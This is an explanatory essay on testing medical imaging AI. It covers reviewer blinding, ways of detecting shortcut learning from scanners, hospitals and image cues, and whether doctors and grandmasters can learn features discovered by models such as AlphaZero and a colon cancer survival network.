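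Better flagging still misses some errors. In the item response theory audit, 81% of flagged items were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of unflagged items. At those rates, a benchmark with 200 flagged items and 9,800 unflagged ones would have 162 such items in the flagged group and 294 in the unflagged group.

The choice of reviewers can also matter. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) compared medical experts with professional fact checkers as judges of disputed errors in medical text. The original annotators' measured precision varied noticeably depending on which group settled the disputes. Without review by either group, an AI judge would have appeared to raise far too many false alarms to be useful.

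### Hiding the model's answer

A reviewer who knows which answer came from the model may give it too much or too little weight. In the study of lung clots, the readers who settled the 95 disputes could see both the model's output and the original report. Vasudevan's reviewers saw the model's answer and its confidence. In the review of expert panels, the panels saw the result of the test under evaluation in 18% of studies.

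Suggested answers can strongly sway a reader's judgment. In a 2023 experiment published in *Radiology*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct grade 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. The right and wrong suggestions accompanied different mammograms, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the drop, but probably not most of it.

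Hiding the model's answer may deprive reviewers of information they need. Nobody would have researched the city's taxis if the model had not suggested that the yellow car was one. The review of expert panels accepts that withholding a result could make the panel less accurate, but recommends withholding it as the more cautious choice. Researchers can also withhold only some results. *Eustachian tube dysfunction* (2018), a study of tests for a middle-ear disorder, hid the results of every test under evaluation except tympanometry, a pressure test that doctors already used routinely.

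Another option is to ask for two verdicts. *HEART-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can predict what a fictional character would do. Three experts answered 176 of its questions without seeing the answer key. All three agreed with it on 157 questions, and two of the three did on the other 19. A fourth expert, who could see the key, then approved it for all 19. The key may well have been right, since two of the three experts had chosen the same answers independently, but a fourth answer given without the key would have been better evidence.

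When a model and its annotators disagree, reviewers could first record their own answer, then see both disputed answers in random order without being told which came from the model. Mixing in cases where the model and annotators agreed would keep reviewers from assuming that every case contains a mistake, and would provide the sample that the FDA recommends. Researchers could also plant some answers they know are wrong. If reviewers changed their first answer to match 15% of the planted ones, that rate would estimate how often people accept a wrong answer simply because they have seen it.

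## Testing whether a new signal is a shortcut

A fair test can show that a model predicts an outcome better than its annotators do, but not how the model does it. The model may still rely on a shortcut. Researchers have several ways to look for shortcuts, but each method misses some.

### Targets the image cannot show

Researchers can train a network on the same images to predict something that should leave no trace in them, as in the study of beer and refried beans. If the network succeeds, the images contain indirect cues that might also help a network predict a disease.

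Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, trained networks on 17,587 hip X-rays to predict fractures, five facts about the patient and 14 about the hospital's procedures. Some of these facts, such as how long a radiologist would take to interpret the image, did not yet exist when the X-ray was taken. The networks did better than chance on all 20 targets. An X-ray can show which scanner the staff used or how badly hurt the patient was, and either could predict how soon someone would read it.

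A network's ability to predict something its input should not reveal, such as who eats beans, does not show that a network trained to diagnose disease uses the same cues. Failure to predict it is also only weak evidence that the data contain no shortcuts. If people at every clinic ate the same amount of beans, a network might recognise each clinic perfectly, but that would not help it predict who ate them.

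### Hospital, scanner and year

Training networks to predict the suspected cues is a more direct test. Badgeley and colleagues' networks identified the scanner model with a ROC AUC of 1.00 and its manufacturer with 0.98, but fractures with only 0.78. The networks also explained 39% of the variance in the year of the X-ray. A cue can work as a shortcut only if it is also related to the disease, and 15 of the 19 patient and hospital variables were significantly related to fracture.

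Some cues affect the whole image. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, built detectors for two of them, contrast and sharpness:

1. They took 46,894 chest X-rays with no sign of disease and changed the contrast, or the sharpness, of half of them.
2. They trained a network to tell the changed images from the rest. It could not learn signs of disease, because there were none.
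3. They checked the detector on COVID-19 X-rays from one health system, which had imaged patients with and without the disease at the same hospitals in the same months. It could barely separate the two groups until the researchers altered the contrast or sharpness of one group, and then it separated them perfectly.
4. They ran it on other COVID-19 collections.

On COVIDx, a public collection, the sharpness and contrast detectors distinguished COVID-19 patients from others with ROC AUCs of 0.84 and 0.81, although neither had learned anything about the disease. On three collections curated by medical professionals, they scored between 0.45 and 0.56. A diagnostic network trained on COVIDx scored 1.00 on COVIDx's own test images but at most 0.61 on the three curated collections. A network trained on the health system's X-rays scored 0.78 on that system's own test images and between 0.75 and 0.79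 on the three curated collections.

A network can also hold information about cues that nobody trained it to predict. *SHORTKIT-ML* is software that looks for this information in a network's embeddings, the lists of numbers it computes from images. It counts a shortcut as possible if

I(E; A | Y) > 0,

which means that among patients with the same diagnosis, Y, the embedding E still carries information about an attribute A, such as the patient's sex.

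The software combines more than 20 detectors, because any one can miss a shortcut or raise a false alarm. Its developers ran 12 on artificial embeddings in which they had planted shortcuts of known strength. Three detectors reported a shortcut every time, even when there was none. Requiring at least seven of the 12 to agree removed the false alarms but would miss the weakest shortcut, which only five flagged.

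On two collections of chest X-rays, between five and eight of 13 detectors flagged information about patients' sex, age or race in the embeddings. Three of the detectors always raise an alarm, and without them the count was between two and five of ten. The evidence for sex is stronger than these counts suggest, because a simple classifier identified sex from one network's embeddings with an F1 of 0.99. Similar classifiers failed to find race, which other detectors flagged. The developers caution that finding an attribute in the embeddings does not show that the network's diagnoses depend on it.

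### New hospitals and periods

As with the knee network, researchers can test a model on hospitals or years that they left out of its training data.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, applied this test to networks that diagnose COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Many developers had taken X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source and X-rays of other people from another, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the disease. DeGrave and colleagues copied this approach with 408 X-rays from journal articles and websites and 112,120 from a US hospital. They also assembled a Spanish dataset, with 1,596 COVID-19 X-rays from several hospitals in one region and 96,270 other X-rays from a single hospital there. They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both:

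| Training data | ROC AUC on new images from the same dataset | ROC AUC on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Journals, websites and a US hospital | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Spanish hospitals | 0.995 | 0.70 |

The networks lost about half of their advantage over guessing (0.5), or slightly more. Simpler networks did no better. The drop persisted when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so it is unlikely that the networks did worse just because the datasets defined the disease differently.

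Some of the accuracy that remained could also come from shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that COVID-19 patients' shoulders tended to appear nearer the top of the image in both datasets, so a network could use shoulder position in either. Networks trained to recognise a patient's sex also kept a ROC AUC of about 0.95 or higher on the other dataset. If COVID-19 was more common among men in both datasets, recognising sex would help a network predict the disease in either. The researchers conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of the disease. They did not measure how much each recurring cue contributed, so the size of that minority is uncertain.

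A drop in score at a new hospital does not prove that a model uses a shortcut either, because real signs of disease may look different on other equipment. *Mask of Truth* describes networks trained on images that showed only the lungs, so they could not have learned to use markers or other cues at the edges of the image. They still scored only 0.53 to 0.60 on whole chest X-rays from another hospital, though part of the drop may have come from switching to whole images.

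### Matched patients

A *confounder* is a variable related both to the disease and to something visible in the image. Suppose staff use the emergency department's scanner for 90% of patients with a hip fracture and 30% of those without one. If we randomly pair a patient who has a fracture with one who doesn't, a network that recognises only the scanner will give the patient with the fracture the higher score in 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% of pairs and give both patients the same score in 34%. Ties count as half, so the network's ROC AUC is 0.63 + 0.17 = 0.80. If researchers instead choose a comparison group without fractures in which 90% were also scanned on that machine, the ROC AUC falls to 0.5.

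Badgeley and colleagues did this with their fracture network. Each test set held 207 X-rays with a fracture and about as many without:

| What the comparison patients matched on | ROC AUC |
|---|---|
| Nothing (chosen at random) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| Age, sex, body-mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| All of these and the hospital's procedures | 0.52 |

With full matching, the network did no better than guessing. The hospital variables alone predicted fractures with a ROC AUC of 0.89, higher than the network's score from the X-ray. Another team's fracture detector kept a ROC AUC of 0.99 after matching, which suggests that a network can learn to recognise the fracture itself. However, that team's data included fewer variables to match on.

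Like statistical adjustment, matching works only for recorded variables. It can also hide a valid signal. If bones become thinner with age and thin bones break more easily, matching on age removes part of what a network could properly learn from bone thickness.

A simpler version of the test leaves out every image that contains a suspected cue. *Computed Tomography-Verified Deep Learning Model for Rib Fracture Prediction and Complication Association* (2026) reports a ROC AUC of 0.874 for all chest X-rays and 0.838 for those without tubes or other devices. It concludes that the model relies on the ribs and not on signs of intensive care. But the confidence interval for the X-rays without devices is 0.70 to 0.98, so the true drop could be large. The test also covers only that one kind of cue.

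### Covering parts of the image

To find where in an image a network gets its information, researchers can cover the region that should matter, then cover everything else instead. *Mask of Truth* did both, using 93,203 chest X-rays from Spain and five conditions, including pneumonia and fluid around the lungs. It trained separate networks on whole images, images without the lungs, and images of the lungs alone.

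Networks reached a ROC AUC of at least 0.74 for every condition even when a rectangle covered the lungs and much of the chest. Predictions from birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam scored lower than the networks for each condition, between 0.60 and 0.77. Networks trained on whole images did better on images showing everything except the lungs than on images showing only the lungs. A radiology resident found only two of 35 cases in images without lungs, and one of those was an enlarged heart that was still visible.

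The networks might have found a real sign of pneumonia that doctors do not know, so the resident's failure alone would not prove that they used shortcuts. But a real sign far outside the lungs is much less plausible than a difference in equipment or patient care. Cues close to the lungs are harder to judge, because fluid can collect just outside the area the researchers had marked as lung. When the researchers gradually uncovered the surroundings of the lungs, accuracy returned nearly to normal well before the whole image was visible, so the networks may have relied on such cues.

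In the same test, networks did not appear to use a shortcut for glaucoma, an eye disease that doctors diagnose partly by comparing the optic disc with the cup, a hollow at its centre. On a set of 1,345 retinal photographs, the networks scored 0.68 with whole images and 0.78 with only the disc. They scored 0.58 without the disc and 0.44 when a rectangle also hid its shape, as expected if they had learned the right sign.

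The researchers then enlarged the visible area around the disc slightly, but only in photographs of eyes with glaucoma. The ROC AUC of the network that saw only the disc rose to 1.0. Disc size alone is not a sign of glaucoma, so the network apparently used the wrong property of the relevant region. The result shows that comparing accuracy with and without a region can miss a shortcut inside it. It does not show how much a network trained on whole images relies on disc size, because the size of a cut-out is easier to detect than the size of a disc in an ordinary photograph.

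Many researchers use heatmaps instead of covering parts of the image. These maps are meant to mark the pixels that most affect a network's output. *"Shortcuts" Causing Bias in Radiology Artificial Intelligence* (Banerjee, Bhattacharjee et al., 2023) reports that they have limited repeatability and usefulness. Some barely change when researchers replace a network's learned settings with random ones, so they may reflect edges in the image more than the network's reasoning.

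### Changing one feature

Editing an image can show whether a particular feature affects a model's output. DeGrave and colleagues took an X-ray of a COVID-19 patient and one of someone without the disease, and swapped the small markers that label the patient's left or right side. For the person without the disease, the network's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to almost 50%. For the COVID-19 patient, it fell only from more than 99.9% to 98.8%, so the marker was not the network's only evidence. As a control, they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, which typically had much smaller effects.

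Image generators can make subtler changes. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) combines two existing generators. A user supplies a chest X-ray and a written request, such as "right upper lobe mass", and gets back an image of the same chest with that finding added. A radiologist and a radiology resident reviewed 800 edited images and judged 93% of them realistic. Six of the eight findings appeared in 89% to 99% of the images that should have contained them. The researchers dropped the other two, emphysema and lung nodules.

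They then edited X-rays of apparently healthy chests and gave them to four diagnostic models. Adding one finding usually raised the models' scores for others. In one model, Ark+, adding a lung mass raised the scores for other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points. Cooke and colleagues interpret this as a shortcut in which any sign of illness counts as evidence for every disease.

Some of the higher scores may have been correct, however. When the researchers asked for fluid in the lungs, 92% of the edited images also showed an enlarged heart, compared with 35% to 50% when they asked for other findings. Editing could also leave traces in the images. Zhang and colleagues' contrast detector separated real X-rays from images made by RoentGen, one of the generators inside RoentMod, with the equivalent of a ROC AUC of 0.95. RoentMod starts from a real image, and Cooke and colleagues found no major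 change in overall brightness, but they acknowledge there may be differences people cannot see. Running the editor without adding a disease would show how much the editing alone affects a model, just as the random patches did for the markers.

Edited images can also help correct a shortcut. Cooke and colleagues trained a network on real X-rays together with edited copies and compared it with one trained on real X-rays from the same collection. On new images from that collection, the ROC AUC for fluid in the lungs rose from 0.77 to 0.90. On Spanish X-rays, it rose for five of six findings, most for hernia (0.78 to 0.90), and fell slightly for lung masses. The network trained with edited copies also responded much less to unrelated findings in edited images, though the same editor had produced the copies it trained on. It tended to underestimate one disease when another was present, because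 each edited training image had only one added finding.

These experiments require researchers to suspect a feature first. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, let software propose the features:

1. They trained networks for eight predictions from retinal photographs, photographs of the front of the eye and chest X-rays, and used only those with a ROC AUC above about 0.8.
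2. They trained an image generator to recreate each image without changing the network's prediction, so it had to preserve whatever the network was using.
3. They varied the generator's internal settings one at a time and kept those that changed the prediction most.
4. They showed the resulting pairs of images to a panel of doctors, social scientists and engineers, who discussed what had changed and why it might matter.

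| Prediction | Feature that made it more likely | Panel's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Smoker | Wider veins in the retina | A known effect of smoking |
| Low haemoglobin | Thicker eyeliner | Probably a shortcut, since low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age |
| High blood sugar | Paler edges of the eyelids | Possibly new, and perhaps a sign of disease in the eyelids' oil glands |
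| Male | More visible blood vessels behind the retina | The reverse of earlier findings, perhaps because of who was in the dataset |

The eye doctors who half-jokingly suggested mascara as a clue to a patient's sex were therefore nearly right, at least for photographs of the front of the eye. The panel also had to consider how patients came to be in the dataset. A pale ring around the cornea made the network less likely to predict high blood sugar, even though both the ring and higher blood sugar are more common in older people. The photographs came from a screening programme that referred its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older people who remained may have been unusually healthy.

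The experts could not explain every change the generator made. In a 2024 article with the same title, Lang and Cole-Lewis describe the method as a way to generate hypotheses, not to establish causes. It shows that a feature affects the network's output, but researchers still have to find out whether and why the feature is related to the disease.

### Which explanations the tests exclude

| Test and reassuring result | Explanation it makes unlikely | Explanation it leaves open |
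|---|---|---|
| A network cannot predict an impossible target | Cues related to that target | Cues related only to the disease |
| Networks cannot predict the hospital, scanner or year | A shortcut through those variables | A shortcut through variables nobody tested |
| The model stays accurate at new hospitals and in new periods | Cues peculiar to the original data | Cues that recur elsewhere |
| The model stays accurate on matched patients | Confounders that researchers recorded and matched | Confounders that nobody recorded |
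| The model needs the relevant region and nothing else | Cues elsewhere in the image | The wrong feature in the right region, or contrast across the whole image |
| The output changes with the proposed sign but not with the suspected cue | Reliance on that cue | Side effects of editing, or cues nobody edited |

A signal could pass all of these tests without anyone knowing what produces it. Suppose pale eyelids predict high blood sugar at every hospital, among patients matched for age and sex, and the network's output changes when researchers edit the eyelid's colour. The paleness could come from diseased oil glands, or from anaemia if people with poorly controlled diabetes are more often anaemic. Both explanations predict the same results in these tests, so researchers would have to examine the glands and measure haemoglobin to tell them apart.

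## Whether people can learn what the model found

If a model has found something new, researchers may be able to teach it to people. Suppose radiologists study examples that a model has picked out and then do better on new scans. The model had apparently found something they lacked. This argument has three premises:

1. *Learning*: people improve because of what the examples have in common, and not because of practice or easier test cases.
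2. *Correctness*: the test measures how often people give the true answer, not how often they give the model's answer.
3. *Transfer*: what they learned also works outside the data in which the model found it.

Researchers can check the learning premise with a comparison group that studies the same number of other examples. The correctness premise matters because pupils can also learn a teacher's mistakes. The transfer premise matters because people, like models, can learn shortcuts. Medical students who studied the COVID-19 X-rays that DeGrave and colleagues collected might notice that certain markers go with the disease, which would help them on new X-rays from the same sources but not on X-rays from elsewhere.

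A failed lesson is harder to interpret. People may fail because there is nothing to learn, because they saw too few examples, or because the feature is too faint for them to see. Failure would be evidence against the signal mainly if the same kind of lesson had taught people a known feature that was just as subtle.

### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

Chess is convenient for testing this because programs play much better than the best people. AlphaZero, from Google DeepMind, learned the game by playing against itself. It uses a network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning, and combines this with a search through possible continuations.

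Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas in the program that human players lack. They represented each concept as a list of weights, v, on the network's internal activations, and searched for concepts as follows:

1. They collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. Such positions probably involve ideas that the program learned late in training.
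2. They compared the continuation AlphaZero chose with worse ones from its search. They then looked for the smallest set of weights that satisfied v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations for the chosen and the worse continuation. Keeping the weights small sets most of them to zero, which removes irrelevant information. For concepts that a good plan avoids, they reversed the inequality.
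3. They found other positions that satisfied the same condition and used them to train an early version of AlphaZero, which had matched the final version's move on less than 20% of them. They tested this "student" on further examples of the concept and compared it with one trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
4. They took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its weights more accurately from the network's activations on AlphaZero's positions than from those on the human ones. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

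Of every 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both filters. The last filter selects ideas that are rare in human games, but people may still know about them. Schut and colleagues note that players with limited time and energy often prefer a safer or simpler move to the best one.

Four grandmasters then tried to learn the surviving concepts. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each round. They first solved the puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and finally solved new ones. The researchers did not describe the concepts or say which puzzles shared a concept.

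| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square in the centre, while AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king's defences before retreating to the same square. In one continuation, this weakness allows White to give up the queen for two lesser pieces and still stand better. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before studying and two of four afterwards. With another concept, which involved gaining space instead of winning back material, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before studying but rejected it in a new puzzle afterwards.

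Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But with eight rises and two falls adding up to a net gain of 11 puzzles, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain is then less than three standard errors above zero, so luck is an unlikely but not remote explanation.

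The main weakness is that no comparison group of players studied other positions, so the grandmasters may simply have learned that these puzzles reward strange-looking moves. Schut and colleagues accept that this could explain part of the gain, but think it less likely with players who routinely look for such moves. A lesson can also have general benefits, since the program's own students who trained on one concept's examples improved on random positions too, and by more than students trained on random positions. Testing each grandmaster on some concepts they had not studied would have helped to separate learning a concept from general improvement.

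The study also counted a solution as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. AlphaZero is strong enough that its choice is good evidence of the best move, but a different move may sometimes be equally good. In the final round, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another, so the scores may understate what they had learned. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. It gives reasonable evidence that the players learned something from AlphaZero, but little evidence that they learned these particular concepts.

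### Fat beside a tumour

In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) could check what people learned from a model against what happened to patients with colon cancer. They developed the model with tissue slides from 3,652 patients at an Austrian hospital. They gave it each patient's survival but did not mark which parts of the tissue mattered. On two further groups from the same hospital, it predicted death from the cancer within five years with ROC AUCs of 0.70 and 0.69.

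Known facts about the patients and their tumours, such as how far the cancer had spread, explained only 18% of the variance in the model's scores. To find out what else the model was using, the researchers used a second network to sort small patches of tissue into 200 groups by appearance. The mix of groups in a patient's tumour explained 73% to 80% of the variance. The group with the highest predicted risk showed small clusters of abnormal tumour cells next to fat, which the researchers named the *tumour adipose feature*. The amount of this feature alone predicted deaths with ROC AUCs of 0.66 and 0.68, not far below the full model's.

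Two pathologists and three other people, all authors of the paper, studied 50 example patches and practised on 50 more. They then judged whether each of 200 new patches showed the feature, and agreed with the software that had sorted the patches on 87.0% to 95.5% of them. The result shows that people can recognise the feature, but not that their judgements predict survival.

*Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues, 2023) tested this at a hospital in Italy. Two pathologists learned the feature from examples. Then, without knowing who had survived, they looked for it under a microscope in tissue from 258 patients. The table gives the *hazard ratio*, which compares the death rate at any given time between patients with the feature and patients without it. The ratios are adjusted for the cancer's stage.

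| Amount of the feature | Patients | Hazard ratio for death | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 138 | 1 | – |
| One place | 26 | 0.91 | 0.46–1.78 |
| Several places | 31 | 1.00 | 0.55–1.84 |
| Widespread | 63 | 1.87 | 1.23–2.85 |

Patients in whom the feature was widespread died at nearly twice the rate of those with none, while smaller amounts made no clear difference. The ratio was still 1.79 after the researchers also adjusted for age, sex, tumour grade and several other known factors. For 90% of patients, the pathologists agreed on whether the feature was widespread (kappa 0.69). For lymphovascular invasion, an established sign that cancer has entered nearby vessels, earlier studies using the standard stain found kappas of only 0.23 to 0.28.

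This study meets the correctness and transfer premises better than the chess study. It used patients' deaths as the correct answers, and the patients came from another country. The study did not test the pathologists' predictions before and after the lesson, but the adjustments suggest that the feature adds information to what they already record. The evidence comes from only one hospital and two pathologists, and Google, which developed the model, helped design the study.

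Other pathologists had meanwhile noticed a similar feature without using a model. At some places on a tumour's edge, cancer cells touch fat directly, with no scar-like tissue or inflammation between them. Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024), in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*, found such contact in 67% of 175 published patches that showed the model's feature and in none of 125 patches that did not. Two groups that found nearly the same feature by different methods are less likely to have made the same mistake, so the feature is more likely to be real. The overlap also shows that an observant pathologist could have noticed the feature unaided.

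The human definition may be better than the model's. Among 138 tumours without direct contact, the 45 that showed the model's feature did not have significantly worse survival than the rest. The group was small, so the feature could still have a modest effect without contact. But if later studies confirm the result, people will have improved on the model's feature by learning it, comparing it with their own and isolating the part that matters.

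### A lesson that mostly failed

Korot and colleagues found that models can tell a man's retina from a woman's in photographs, even those from a hospital that supplied no training data. Delavari and colleagues cite earlier tests in which eye doctors could not do this. Dieck and colleagues, whose network was right 82.9% of the time, tried to teach people with an online quiz. A tutorial explained visible clues such as the angle between veins near the optic disc. Participants practised on 50 photographs with feedback, then classified another 50 without it.

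The 210 people who finished averaged 54% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Eye doctors did no better than anyone else. The best participants reached about 70%, but that is weak evidence of special talent, because about three of the 210 would reach that level by chance if everyone's true accuracy were 54%.

The average was better than chance by a statistically significant margin, so the lesson helped somewhat, but people gained only a small part of the network's ability. The photographs that were easy for people also seem to have differed from those that were easy for the network, since Dieck and colleagues found no significant correlation between people's success on a photograph and the network's confidence. The quiz taught the clues that the researchers had identified, so it tested their explanation of the network more than the full signal the network used.

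The lesson therefore mostly failed even though the signal is real. People may be able to measure what they cannot judge by eye. Dieck and colleagues describe a 2020 formula by Yamashita and colleagues that combines features people had identified without a neural network, such as vessel angles and the shape of the optic disc. The formula identified sex with a ROC AUC of 0.78.

### New words and weak cues

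In a 2025 position paper, John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argue that people need new words for machine concepts. Any description in ordinary language will make a new concept resemble familiar ones, because the words already have meanings. In the chess study, Schut and colleagues, including Kim, avoided this problem by teaching with examples, but they could not say exactly what united the examples of one concept.

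A name for a feature lets people compare observations, as pathologists did with the tumour adipose feature, but it can also make a loose collection of things look like a single discovery. Reitsam and colleagues found that some patches the software had assigned to this feature contained inflammation or nerve tissue that merely resembled cancer cells. *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors* (2023), which found a similar feature involving fat and inflammation, cautions that there may be no precise definition that fits every patch in such a group. A name is most useful when researchers can also say what it excludes.

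Some signals may be spread across so many weak cues that no single cue is worth naming. Suppose an image contains 1,000 independent cues, each of which points to the right diagnosis 52% of the time. A model that counts every cue as a vote is right about 90% of the time. A person who has learned nine of the cues and follows the majority is right about 55% of the time, not much better than the quiz participants. Learning even one cue from examples would be nearly impossible, because in 50 practice images it would point to the right diagnosis about 26 times, while a useless cue would do so about 25 times.

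The signal in this example could be valid and still impossible to teach. Chest X-rays may contain information about race in this form. But a shortcut can also consist of many weak cues, such as faint traces that a scanner leaves across an image. So failure to teach a signal does not help researchers decide whether it is valid, and they still have to test it on other patients and equipment.

### Whether doctors should wait for an explanation

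Some people think doctors should not rely on a model in high-stakes decisions until someone can explain its answers. Wulczyn and colleagues consider explanations important for building the trust that doctors need to adopt such models. Explanations can also help researchers predict where a model will fail. If they know that a network uses eyeliner to predict low haemoglobin, they can expect it to do badly on people without eyeliner.

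People usually reply that medicine already accepts treatments nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before pharmacologists worked out how it relieves pain, and nobody yet knows exactly how lithium steadies mood. Doctors use these drugs because patients who take them do better.

That reply supports using an unexplained model only after comparable tests on patients, such as the Swedish mammography trial, which tested a model whose scores nobody can fully explain. Even after a successful trial, hospitals have more reason to keep checking a model's results than a drug's, because a lithium tablet contains the same substance in every hospital, while a new scanner can change the images a model receives.

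The two sides may also mean different things by an explanation. One kind identifies the feature a model uses, and another covers why that feature predicts the outcome. For colon cancer, researchers have made good progress on the first and much less on the second. Reitsam and colleagues found that genes involved in handling fat were more active in tumours with the feature. This suggests that contact with fat helps the cancer grow, but they have not shown that it does. Pathologists could learn to recognise the feature without knowing this. Requiring the second kind of explanation would rule out lithium as well as many models. Asking for the first kind is more reasonable, especially when a trial is impractical, because it gives researchers a specific feature to check for shortcuts.

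Even that requirement can reduce accuracy, by an amount that depends on how much of the signal people can learn. Doctors could stop using the model and rely only on the feature they learned from it. In colon cancer, they might lose little accuracy, because software that measured only the tumour adipose feature predicted deaths almost as well as the full model. Pathologists' scores are coarser, however, and might predict less well. With the retinal photographs, relying on what people learned would have reduced accuracy from 83% to 54%.
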